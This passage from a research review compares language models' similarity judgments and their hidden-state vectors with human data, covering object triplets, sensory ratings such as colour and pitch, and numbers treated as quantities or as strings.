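Tuning could improve agreement by changing how a model organises concepts, or by making it better at answering the question. Studdiford and colleagues argue that the task requires both broad knowledge and the ability to use it as instructed. Agreement correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning and knowledge tasks, and at 0.68 with scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as to use a required format.

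IFEval and BIG-Bench Hard scores correlate at only 0.44, so the two tests measure partly different things. If all three correlations come from the same models, they imply a correlation of 0.59 between agreement and IFEval among models with equal BIG-Bench Hard scores. So of two models that know and reason equally well, the one that follows instructions better will tend to look more human-like on this task. We would expect this if part of the gain comes from how models answer.

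Randomness in the answers could have a similar effect. The researchers used each model's default settings, which usually include some randomness in the choice of words. Suppose a pretrained model gives "guitar" a probability of 0.6 as the closest match for "banjo", and a tuned version gives it 0.99. Both favour "guitar", but the pretrained model will name something else 40% of the time, so its fitted space will be noisier and will probably match people's less well. With enough questions the noise would average out, but 35,000 is not far above the 26,900 that Studdiford and colleagues estimated as the minimum for a reliable space.

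Many pretrained models score so low that the scores may hardly reflect the models' concepts. Two unrelated sets of 128 points in 30 dimensions will usually have an R² above zero, because Procrustes analysis finds the rotation that best aligns them. An R² of about 0.1, like that of the pretrained Qwen-2.5-7B, may therefore be close to what random answers would produce. Yet in the study by Linhardt and colleagues, the same model's vectors matched the human choice in 66% of the triplets, clearly better than guessing.

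The model listed as gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.087 in the ranking, which is puzzling because a model of that name gave the best similarity ratings in the study by Snelder and colleagues. Studdiford and colleagues cite the paper on GPT-NeoX-20B, an unrelated model from 2022, as the source for their model, so it is unclear which of the two they tested.

Linhardt and colleagues measured vectors before and after instruction tuning but collected answers only from the tuned models. Studdiford and colleagues measured answers before and after tuning but did not measure vectors. Both studies include the tuned and untuned versions of three models, so a rough comparison is possible. The vector columns give the share of word triplets on which the model matched the human majority, and the answer columns give R² with the human THINGS space, so only the direction and relative size of the changes can be compared.

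| Model | Vectors before | Vectors after | Answers before | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.126 | 0.321 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.178 | 0.440 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.104 | 0.459 |

In Gemma2-2B, instruction tuning more than doubled the R² of the answers but barely changed the vectors' agreement with people, so most of the improvement probably comes from the model answering the question better. In Qwen-2.5-7B, both measures improved a great deal, so its representations may have become more human-like too. The vectors' scores rose by similar amounts, between 0.11 and 0.19, in the other Qwen models and Minitron-4B. In the Llama and OpenELM families, they changed by at most 0.02.

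But even the jumps in Qwen and Minitron are not clear evidence that tuning reorganised the models' concepts, because the pretrained and tuned versions received different input. Linhardt and colleagues gave the pretrained models each word by itself, or after a start marker if the model required one. They gave the tuned models the same word inside a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message begins and ends, so the word always had other text before it. As Ranjan's experiments with text-embedding models showed, a few added words can greatly change the cosines.

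A simple control would be to run the tuned models on bare words and the pretrained models on words inside the template. If the pretrained Qwen vectors also rose to about 0.79 with the template, the input would explain the jump. If they stayed at 0.66, the change would have to come from the tuning.

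## What happens with objects, colours and sounds?

People know lemons by sight, taste and touch, while a model trained on text alone has only descriptions of them. If that difference matters, a model's answers and its vectors should both agree less with people when a judgment depends on the senses. Studies of everyday objects support this for colour and texture. Yet chat models rate the similarity of colours and musical tones well when given them as codes or numbers.

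### Naming the odd one out

McKnight and Fyshe (2024), in *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, gave GPT-3.5 the names of the objects in 1.46 million THINGS triplets and asked which one didn't match. The people who had judged these triplets saw photographs. GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on the order of the names, while people's answers depended very little on order. McKnight and Fyshe therefore gave the model each triplet in all six orders and took the most frequent answer. They then fitted behavioural embeddings to these answers, using the dot-product formula that Zheng and colleagues had applied to people's choices.

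To score the embeddings, McKnight and Fyshe calculated the similarity of every pair of objects and correlated these similarities with those from a separate set of human choices. GPT-3.5 scored 0.44. Embeddings fitted to only an eighth of the human data, about 180,000 choices, scored 0.85, so noise in the human data can't explain GPT-3.5's low score.

The size of the gap depends on the similarity measure, though. These scores use dot products. With cosines, GPT-3.5 still scores 0.44, but the embeddings from an eighth of the human data drop to 0.64, which halves the gap. Unlike cosines, dot products depend on the vectors' lengths, which seem to match particularly well across the human embeddings.

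The fitted dimensions show where GPT-3.5 and people differ. Members of the research team looked at the objects that scored high and low on each of GPT-3.5's 39 largest dimensions and gave the dimensions names such as "food-related" and "animal-related". More than half of the dimensions correlated above 0.5 with a human dimension of a similar name. Several of the human dimensions that GPT-3.5 captured worst were about colour, including "red", "colorful" and "wood/brownish".

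McKnight and Fyshe also added GPT-3.5's answers to smaller sets of human choices. This lowered agreement with people at every proportion they tried, even though the fitting program had more data. If GPT-3.5's answers had been a slightly noisier version of people's, the extra data should have helped, at least when human choices were scarce. This suggests that GPT-3.5 judges some triplets by different properties than people do.

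Du and colleagues reported a similar experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, using GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google model that accepts images. According to the summary in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), they fitted a 66-dimensional space to each model's choices and found easily interpreted dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern". Both spaces aligned strongly with the human one and with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. But a model can have recognisable dimensions without its similarities closely matching human ones, as the 0.44 for GPT-3.5 in the earlier study shows.

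### Vectors from definitions

Hidden states can also predict the human choices in THINGS. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu and colleagues took these states from LLaMA3-70B, a pretrained model from Meta. They gave the model a description of each object instead of its name, which avoids the ambiguity of words such as "bat". Each prompt began with examples that paired other descriptions with the right words. Given "Earth's natural satellite", the model should predict "moon", and the hidden state from which it makes that prediction serves as the vector for the concept. With 24 examples, the model produced exactly the intended word 89% of the time.

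For each triplet, the researchers found the two objects with the most similar vectors and counted the third as the odd one out. The table gives the share of human choices that each set of vectors predicted. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows how much of the gap between guessing (33.3%) and the noise ceiling (67.7%) each set covers.

| Vectors | Human choices predicted | Share of the way to the ceiling |
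|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B, from definitions | 52.4% | 56% |
| DeConf, one vector per word sense | 49.7% | 48% |
| FastText, one vector per word | 43.5% | 30% |

DeConf, a set of static vectors that separates the senses of a word, achieves about 70% of LLaMA3-70B's improvement over FastText. Much of the improvement may therefore come from identifying which sense of a word is meant, and less from the large model's richer knowledge.

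Definitions helped even more on SimLex-999, where LLaMA3-70B's vectors correlated with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText. The best text-embedding model in Ranjan's tests reached 0.69 with its best prompt. The definitions themselves may account for some of the correlation, because a definition usually begins with the kind of thing a word refers to, and SimLex-999 measures likeness in kind. Still, the result shows that cosines between hidden states can separate similarity from relatedness if the model gets suitable input.

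The vectors also sorted the THINGS objects into categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy. Their errors on the triplets were concentrated where people had chosen by colour or texture. The vectors might contain colour information that other dimensions outweigh in the cosine. To check, Xu and colleagues predicted each dimension of the human THINGS space from the vectors using regression, which fits the weights to the data. Colour was still predicted worst, followed by texture and shape. The information is therefore either missing from the vectors or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

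Brain scans of people looking at pictures of the objects support the same conclusion. The human THINGS space explained some activity in early visual areas that LLaMA3-70B's vectors did not. The activity that only the vectors explained was mostly in later visual areas, which respond to categories such as faces and places.

GPT-3.5's answers and LLaMA3-70B's vectors were both weak on colour. Some of this shortfall comes from the test itself. If the photograph shows a red car, neither the word "car" nor its definition indicates the colour, so a person who had read only the definition would miss it too.

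We can't tell from the two studies whether answers or vectors do better on objects. The studies used different models, one given names and the other definitions. Their scores aren't comparable either. For the 1.46 million choices that McKnight and Fyshe used, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives a ceiling of 67.2%, but that ceiling applies to predictions of individual choices, whereas GPT-3.5's 0.44 is a correlation between fitted spaces.

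### Ratings and cosines on the same objects

Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024), in *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, scored ratings and cosines in the same way. In an older experiment, eight people had used a slider to rate how related the words were in each of 2,211 pairs, drawn from 67 words for objects, such as "cow", "goat" and "phone". The researchers asked chat models for the same ratings and calculated cosines from several sets of vectors. They compared both with the human ratings and, for the 55 objects that also appear in THINGS, with distances in the human THINGS space, which is based on photographs. The table gives the rank correlations.

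| Measure | Human ratings of 67 words | Human THINGS space, 55 objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ratings of words | 0.740 | 0.686 |
| Gemma2-9B, ratings of words | 0.658 | 0.612 |
| GloVe, cosines | 0.643 | 0.678 |
| GPT-4o, ratings of photographs | – | 0.606 |
| People's ratings of words | – | 0.729 |

In the last row, even people's word ratings correlate with the photograph-based space at only 0.729, which shows how much the switch from words to photographs matters. Compared with that, GPT-4o's 0.686 is quite good, and so is the 0.678 from GloVe, a set of static word vectors from 2014. GPT-4o leads GloVe by almost 0.10 when both are compared with people's ratings of words, but by less than 0.01 when they are compared with people's choices among photographs. Part of its lead on the ratings may therefore come from doing the same task as the people, although the change from 67 to 55 objects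 could also have had an effect.

GPT-4o's lead also depends on the kind of pair. For pairs from the same broad category, such as "cow" and "goat", GloVe's cosines matched people's ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did (0.80 against 0.78). For pairs from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone", GPT-4o did better (0.60 against 0.49). De Deyne found a similar pattern with his triads, where GPT-4's lead over word2vec was largest for random words. But most models matched people less well across categories than within them. The better models rated nearly all cross-category pairs close to zero, while people still saw some differences among those pairs.

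Like most of the word-pair studies, this one took ratings and cosines from different models. It shows that simple static vectors can rival a large chat model's ratings for common objects, but not how well GPT-4o's own vectors would have done.

### Does seeing the objects help?

GPT-4o's ratings of the THINGS photographs correlated with the human space at 0.606, below the 0.686 it reached from the objects' names alone. This is evidence against the idea that models do worse because they lack sight.

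Ogg and colleagues also had each model describe every photograph and then rate pairs of its own descriptions. This raised the correlation to 0.653 for GPT-4o, and from 0.537 to 0.665 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote the descriptions from the same photographs, so they had evidently recognised the objects well enough, but they seem to have had difficulty comparing two images directly.

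Materials are a harder case because their names tell us little about how a surface looks. A conference abstract, *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, reports that GPT-4o and people made the same choice in 47% of triplets, compared with 33% expected from guessing. How good this is depends on how often two people would make the same choice.

These models are two years old, and image processing has improved a great deal since. Still, the results show that access to images doesn't automatically make a model judge objects more like people do.

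### Colours, tones and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on colour, pitch, loudness, spoken consonants, taste and timbre (the quality that makes an oboe sound different from a flute).

Two years earlier, in *Words Are All You Need?*, many of the same researchers had compared vectors made from people's descriptions of images, sounds and videos. The 2024 study used elicited ratings and mostly did not use human descriptions. For example, the prompt gave a colour as a hex code, the six-character code used on web pages (pure red is #FF0000). Each prompt explained the rating scale and gave three example pairs with their human ratings. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair and correlated the averages with the human data. The table gives the main result for each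 sense.

| Sense | Items | Human data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | Ratings | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Confusions | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | Ratings | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | Ratings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Confusions | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Ratings | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

For loudness and taste, the human data record how often people mistook one item for another. If p(x, y) is the share of times that people took x for y, the similarity of x and y is

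s = √[p(x, y) × p(y, x) / (p(x, x) × p(y, y))].

Suppose people mistake salt for a salt substitute 20% of the time and the substitute for salt 30% of the time. They identify salt correctly 60% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. The similarity is then √((0.2 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.5)) = 0.45. A chat model's ratings can therefore agree with human data based on identification errors rather than ratings, though the agreement for taste was only moderate.

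Marjieh and colleagues collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants, so the models can't have seen those in training. The reliability of the average ratings was 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, which is about how well they would correlate with the averages from a second group of the same size. GPT-4's correlations with the human averages are close to both values, which is why the researchers describe its performance as on par with people's. A perfect measure would correlate with the human averages at the square root of their reliability, which is 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. GPT-4 is close to this limit for pitch but well below it for consonants.

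The three best results are all for senses where a number describes the item. The eight loudness levels run from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so a model could do well just by subtracting one level from another. No such number describes the taste of quinine or the sound of an oboe.

Subtraction can't explain the pitch ratings, however. People hear two notes an octave apart, where one has twice the frequency of the other, as more alike than notes slightly closer together. The models' ratings had the same peak at exactly one octave. To test whether the models were relying on memorised tables of the frequencies of musical notes, the researchers shifted each frequency slightly at random. GPT-4's correlation rose from 0.92 to 0.95, so it didn't need such tables. Asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 mentioned octaves for 10 of the 13 pairs that were an octave apart. A model's explanation may not describe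 how it arrived at an answer, but knowledge of music theory would produce the octave peak without any experience of hearing.

The form of the input mattered for colours too:

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | 0.84 |
| Colour names, such as "amber" | 0.79 |
| Pictures of the two colours | 0.77 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | 0.53 |

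GPT-4 again did no better with pictures than with text, although it gave only one rating per pair of pictures and saw no examples. The input in the last row is the closest to the human descriptions used in the earlier study, and it produced by far the lowest correlation even though GPT-4 was still giving ratings. So if cosines between descriptions agree less with people than ratings of hex codes do, the cause may be the descriptions rather than the cosines.

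A good score on one colour task doesn't guarantee a good score on another. When the researchers replaced hex codes with two other systems of colour coordinates, GPT-4's similarity ratings remained good, but it got worse at choosing a name for each colour. The researchers suggest that hex codes are so common in web pages that GPT-4 learned to name colours mainly from them.

These results are compatible with the trouble that models have with colour in THINGS, because the two tests require different information. Hex codes specify the colours being rated, so the model only needs to represent how colours relate to one another. That is not enough for a THINGS triplet, where the model has to determine the colour of the photographed object and predict that people will care more about the colour than about what the object is for.

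### Rating one property at a time

Researchers can find out which properties a model gets wrong by asking it to rate single words, for example on how pleasant a thing is or how strongly people experience it by touch. An overall similarity rating doesn't show this. A word's ratings also form a short vector, so comparing two words' vectors is another way to calculate their similarity.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people rated 4,442 words on scales for emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and movement. Both models agreed strongly with people on the scales that don't involve the senses or movement, and less well on those that do. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

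Researchers disagree about why GPT-4 improved. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* links the improvement to GPT-4's training on images, which also seems to have helped with related properties such as touch. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch, taste and consonants as on colour, and attribute the gain to richer training on text. Neither comparison can show which explanation is right, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images. Comparing two models that differed only in whether their training included images would be a much better test.

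Hidden states predict people's ratings of single properties well. Xu and colleagues used LLaMA3-70B's hidden states to predict ratings on 52 scales, each covering one property of one category, such as the speed of animals. The median correlation was 0.82, and 48 scales had correlations above 0.5. The lowest was for the age of clothing. Static vectors were less accurate on most scales.

Vectors are weak on the senses too. In Xu and colleagues' other results, the same vectors do poorly on colour and texture. People often write about an animal's speed and size, so a model can learn that cheetahs are fast without seeing one run. The sensory and motor scales measure how people experience a thing, which they have less reason to write down. The evidence best fits the view that both measures are strong on the physical facts that text records and weak on the perceptual details it leaves out. No study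 has tested this by applying the same sensory scales to both a model's answers and its hidden states.

Poor sensory ratings may also barely reduce a model's overall agreement with people about similarity. On Linhardt and colleagues' word triplets, even people's own sensory and motor ratings predicted the majority's choices less well than small models' vectors did. People evidently judge closeness of meaning by more than what they see, feel or do.

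### Average agreement and individual people

Almost all of these scores compare a model with the average of many people's ratings. If one person rates the similarity of a tomato and an apple as 20 out of 100 and another rates it as 80, a model that always rates this pair 50 matches their average exactly, even though it differs from each person by 30 points.

Ogg and colleagues tested whether models reproduce the differences between people's ratings by running each model repeatedly as a set of simulated participants. In the main version, they gave each participant a title and a surname, such as "Ms. Olson", which produced 24 participants per model. Correlations between pairs of the eight human raters ranged from 0.36 to 0.65, with a median of 0.50. GPT-4o's simulated participants agreed with each other far more than the human raters did. Its ratings correlated with the human average at 0.74,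 higher than the correlation between any two human raters.

The intraclass correlation measures how closely a group of raters agrees, with 1 meaning identical ratings. It was 0.49 for the human raters. Gemma-7B's ratings (0.42) and GPT-4o's ratings of photographs (0.44 to 0.50) came close, but they agreed less well with the human average than GPT-4o's ratings of words did. No model's ratings both varied about as much as people's and agreed strongly with the human average.

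Giving the simulated participants invented names and titles did not improve the match with the average either. GPT-4o's agreement was slightly higher without them, at 0.758 compared with 0.740. Changing the temperature made the simulated participants more or less alike but hardly affected GPT-4's average agreement, which stayed between 0.69 and 0.70. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, a shorter report on the same project, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had already set the temperature above the default to encourage varied answers. No model in that report matched both the range and the typical level of agreement among people.

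Random variation is a poor substitute for individual differences. Hebart and colleagues found that much of the disagreement between people on THINGS triplets is stable. Raising a model's temperature makes its answers vary from one run to the next, but it doesn't give any simulated participant a lasting tendency to judge by colour or by use.

The study of materials found a similar uniformity. A six-dimensional space could account for all of GPT-4o's choices. A single space fitted people's choices less well, perhaps because different people paid attention to different properties.

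With only eight human raters, the study by Ogg and colleagues can't show precisely how much variety a model should have, but it does show that a high correlation with the average is weak evidence that a model could stand in for individual participants. On average, GPT-4o matched individual people no more closely than it matched the group. The highest correlation between a simulated participant and a human one was 0.63, from GPT-4o-mini, while that model's averaged ratings had a correlation of 0.75 with the human average. Cosines are even more limited in this respect, because a fixed pair of vectors always gives the same similarity and so represents, at best, a single typical judge.

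## How closely do a model's judgments match its own activations?

Agreement with people can't show how well a model's answers match its own hidden states. If the answers and the hidden states each match the human choice on 80% of triplets, they could still disagree with each other on up to 40%. Direct comparison within one model shows a moderate match, which depends heavily on how the researcher asks the questions and which vectors they take from the hidden states. Other models' hidden states predict a model's hidden states much better than its own answers do.

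### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

Schiekiera and colleagues compared judgments with activations in eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Over more than 17.5 million trials, the models responded to cues drawn from 5,000 nouns, either by picking two of 16 candidates (forced choice) or by listing five words (free association). For each task, the researchers entered the answers in a cue–response table and counted two nouns as similar if their rows were similar.

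Forced choice fills much more of this table than free association does, because the roughly 610 usable picks for a cue are all different words. Two unrelated cues would share about 74 picks by chance (610 × 610 / 5,000), so overlap can be measured both above and below that level. In free association, two cues often share no responses. Giving common responses less weight and compressing the table improved the free-association results but made little difference to forced choice.

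The researchers computed mean-centred cosines from each model's activations at each layer and correlated them with the behavioural similarities over 500,000 pairs of nouns. They also correlated the behavioural similarities with cosines from FastText, BERT and the *cross-model consensus*, which averages the cosines from every layer of the other seven models. The table gives the mean correlations across all models, layers and contexts.

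| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Other seven models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A model's forced choices match its hidden states more closely than FastText does, but its free associations do not. Schiekiera and colleagues say that forced choice recovers about 58% of the consensus's alignment, the ratio of the two correlations (0.43 and 0.74). Squaring the correlations to compare shares of variance gives roughly 0.18 and 0.55, so by that measure forced choice recovers only about a third.

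Free association identifies a word's closest neighbours almost as well as forced choice does, but gives little information about how the thousands of other words compare. On average, 18% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states are also among its five nearest by free association, compared with 20% for forced choice. The difference is larger for the 200 nearest neighbours, where forced choice reaches 29%. The consensus shares more than half of the neighbours, whether five or 200 are counted.

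Forced choice also matches the hidden states better for common nouns (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37). Its advantage over free association is largest for abstract nouns, such as those for thoughts and feelings, and smaller for concrete nouns, such as those for plants and food. For nouns of quantity, the two tasks match the hidden states equally well.

### The effect of context and layer

The hidden states came from four contexts: 50 web sentences, averaged together; a question about the word's meaning; the forced-choice instructions without the candidates; and the free-association instructions. Forced-choice similarity correlated with hidden-state similarity at 0.35 for the web sentences, 0.43 for the question and 0.46 for each set of instructions.

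The last result is surprising because we might expect the forced-choice answers to match vectors from the forced-choice instructions best. When instructions replaced the web sentences, the match also rose for the other sources, from 0.15 to 0.21 for FastText and from 0.57 to about 0.80 for the consensus. These are increases of about 40%, compared with about 30% for forced choice. Putting a word in a short instruction therefore seems to give vectors that are easier to match in general, rather than especially close to the model's answers.

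The context also changes which layer matches best. Activations match the forced-choice judgments most closely about 30% of the way through the network when the context is the question or the instructions, and about 72% of the way through when it is the web sentences.

Together, these choices can change a study's conclusion. Averaged over layers, the correlation was 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B with the forced-choice instructions and 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with the web sentences. A researcher who tested only the second combination would have concluded that a model's answers are almost unrelated to its activations.

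### Predicting similarities for new words

A correlation of 0.43 could come entirely from knowledge that all language models share, such as that dogs are more like cats than like ceilings. To test whether a model's answers add anything to this shared knowledge, Schiekiera and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the cosine similarities between each model's hidden states. They fitted the regression on pairs from 4,000 of the nouns and tested it on all 499,500 pairs of the remaining 1,000, so both words in every test pair were new.

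FastText, BERT and the consensus together reached an average R² of 0.569. Adding the similarities from both behavioural tasks raised it to 0.587. The model's own answers therefore explained about 4% of the variance that the other sources left unexplained.

The paper's figures for this gain don't quite agree. It states that forced choice adds 0.022 and free association 0.002, but the two averages differ by only 0.018, and rounding can't account for the discrepancy. Without mean-centring, the averages rise by 0.010, from 0.493 to 0.503, which is more than the stated forced-choice gain of 0.004. The paper explains neither mismatch. The average gain is small on any of these figures, but individual gains vary a lot, reaching 0.159 for Gemma-2-9B with the web sentences.

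### What do a model's own answers add?

Schiekiera and colleagues conclude that forced choice carries "model-specific structure". As further support, they had a simple classifier identify the model from a noun's similarities to 1,000 other nouns. The classifier was right 99.96% of the time with forced-choice similarities and 58.7% of the time with free-association similarities. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

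The classifier shows that the models answer differently, but not that the differences come from how their hidden states are arranged. One model's answers might be noisier than another's, for example, which would lower all its similarities and make it easy to recognise. The regression is better evidence because it predicts the hidden states directly, but its gain could still come from general knowledge that the consensus misses. A decisive test would replace the model's own forced choices with another model's. If the other model's choices improved the prediction just as much, the gain would not be specific to the model.

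Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used this kind of control on a related problem. They asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assign to pieces of text. A model would count as introspecting if its answers predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a second model with nearly identical knowledge. The models failed this test. The result shows why comparing a model only with itself isn't enough, but it doesn't refute Schiekiera and colleagues, because it concerns probabilities rather than hidden-state similarities.

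Comparing 0.74 with 0.43 is slightly unfair because the consensus has some advantages. Its vectors come from the same texts as the target model's, and the researchers centred and compared them in the same way. If a word's spelling or position in the prompt distorts the cosines in one model, it may well distort them similarly in the others. The consensus also averages about 250 tables, which removes much of the noise, while forced choice records only which two words the model picked.

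Still, much of the agreement between models is probably real. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different families develop equivalent structures for numbers, and that researchers can often exchange one model's number representations for another's. Models that learn to predict similar text may arrange many concepts in similar ways.

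Schiekiera and colleagues suggest using forced choice to estimate a closed model's hidden similarities from outside. Their results suggest that averaging the hidden states of several open models would give a better estimate, without querying the closed model at all. That would work only if the closed model resembled the open ones, which nobody outside the company can check. Forced-choice questions would then be most useful for finding where the closed model differs from the open ones.

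### Numbers as quantities and as strings

A model's answers and activations partly agree for nouns, but it is hard to say what they agree about. Numbers make this easier because they can be alike in two obvious ways. As a quantity, 785 is closer to 791 than to 685, but as a string of digits it is closer to 685, because only one digit differs. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, tested which kind of likeness models use.

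They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. That took a million ratings per model, since they asked about each pair in both orders. They then tried to explain the ratings with two formulas. The first is the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of digits that one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. The second is a distance between quantities,

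d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that it also works for 0. For positive numbers, this is simply 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. It reflects how people perceive quantities: 10 and 20 seem further apart than 910 and 920.

For 785 and 685, the distance between quantities is 1 − 685/785 = 0.13 and the Levenshtein distance is 1. For 785 and 791, the distance between quantities is only 0.01, but the Levenshtein distance is 2. So 791 is more similar to 785 by quantity, while 685 is more similar by Levenshtein distance.

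The ratings followed both the quantities and the strings. Marjieh and colleagues also varied the prompt by writing each number inside int( ) or str( ), programmers' labels for whole numbers and text. The table gives the average share of variance in the ratings that each formula explained. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how much the string formula explains beyond what the quantities explain.

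| Prompt | Quantity alone | String alone | Both | Added by string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| int( ) | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| str( ) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The labels shift the mixture in the expected direction, but the digits still affect the ratings with int( ), and quantity still explains more than the string does with str( ). In all six models, each number from 0 to 999 is a single token, so the models don't receive the digits separately and must have learned which tokens have digits in common.

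Models differ in how well quantity and the string explain their ratings. For plain numbers, quantity explained 0.78 of the variance in Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and the string explained 0.11. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.43 and 0.36. When the researchers wrote the numbers in base 4, the string explained more than quantity in both models. Possible reasons are that the notation is unfamiliar and that base-4 numbers, which have up to five digits, may no longer fit into one token.

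A model whose similarity ratings follow the digits may still compare quantities correctly in a practical task. The researchers also gave the models a target concentration for a compound, such as 785 parts per million, and asked them to choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in only 0.02% of such cases, although its similarity ratings depended strongly on the digits. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37% of cases, and in 47% with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o may have taken "similar" in the rating task to include how the numbers look, which would be a reasonable reading of a vague question.

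### Does the mixture exist inside the model?

Marjieh and colleagues looked for the same mixture in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they examined internally. They trained two linear probes on the hidden state at the end of the rating prompt, just before the model answers, using 9,500 pairs of numbers. One probe predicts the string distance and the other predicts the distance between quantities. The table shows how each probe's predictions correlate with both distances for all pairs of numbers below 500.

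| Probe | Distance between quantities | String distance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on quantity | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Trained on strings | 0.527 | 0.650 |

Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because the two distances correlate at 0.266. If the quantity probe's output reflected only quantity distance and unrelated noise, its correlation with string distance would be about 0.917 × 0.266 = 0.24, but it is 0.39. The same calculation for the string probe gives a correlation of 0.17 with quantity distance, but the actual value is 0.53. Each probe therefore correlates with the other distance more than the overlap between the distances explains, especially the string probe. This supports the view that Llama's hidden states mix the two kinds of likeness, as the prompted ratings do.

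The probe results are weaker evidence that the ratings closely match the activations. The researchers trained the probes on the two formulas, not on Llama's ratings, and did not report how well the probes' predictions correlate with those ratings. A probe can also detect string distance in a hidden state even if that information has little effect on the answer. And because the model has already processed both numbers and the question when the hidden state is recorded, that state reflects what the model has computed about the pair, which may differ from how it represents each number separately. The internal analysis used only the plain prompt, so it's unknown whether int( ) and str( ) shift the hidden states as they shift the ratings.

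In the preprint *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, independent researcher Cacioli (2026) put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into sentences such as "The number [N] is a quantity" and compared the numbers' hidden states in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. In every later layer, the distances between the hidden states followed the differences between the numbers' logarithms better than the differences between the numbers themselves. In the two main models, Llama and Mistral, size accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.

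Cacioli takes this as an answer to the claim that models mix quantities with strings, but the control covers only string length. 785 and 685 share two digits, which a count of their digits can't detect. The sentences also present the number as a quantity, much as int( ) does. The two studies are therefore compatible, because in a sentence about quantities the vectors may be arranged mainly by size and still carry information about the digits.

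Text-embedding models appear to rely on digits even more. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) compared 24 of them and found that in 19, cosine similarities followed the written form of the numbers more closely than their values. A researcher who used such a model in place of a chat model's hidden states could easily overestimate how much the chat model represents numbers as strings.

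### When the activations are right and the answer is wrong

Questions about which number is larger have correct answers, so when a model's answers and activations disagree, they can show which is wrong. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Linear probes on their hidden states identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. When both numbers were in the same notation, the models made no mistakes.

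Two of the models almost always named the second number, whatever the values were. Their answers therefore give very little information about how they represent numbers, just as the answers of the smallest models in the study by Linhardt and colleagues gave little information about word meanings.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because the researchers trained them on this task and gave the models only one example. Training the models to answer the same kind of question raised their average accuracy from 57% to 92%, close to the probes' average of 96%. Training both therefore closes most of the gap, though training a model changes its hidden states as well as its answers.

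Cacioli reports a similar gap, but part of it is doubtful. Mistral was right only 50% of the time when asked which of two ordinary numbers was larger, although its vectors were neatly arranged by size. But both models scored above 97% on another set of such comparisons in the same study. The question's format probably caused the low score, since Mistral kept choosing the answer in the same position. Both models did no better than guessing when comparing lengths of time or distances. These questions mixed units, such as days and years, so the models may have failed to convert the units rather than to compare the sizes.

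Cacioli's most informative test shifted Llama's hidden states along the direction that tracks size. This affected the model's comparisons about four times as much as shifts in random directions did, but only at an early layer. At the later layer where the vectors were most neatly arranged by size, the shift had hardly more effect than a random one. The effect at the early layer was small, about 3 percentage points, and the later layers may use size in a way that a shift in one direction can't reveal. But if the result holds up, the layer with the tidiest similarities need not be the one that produces the answer, and a researcher who compares answers only with that layer may miss the one that does.

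## Why do the two measures diverge?

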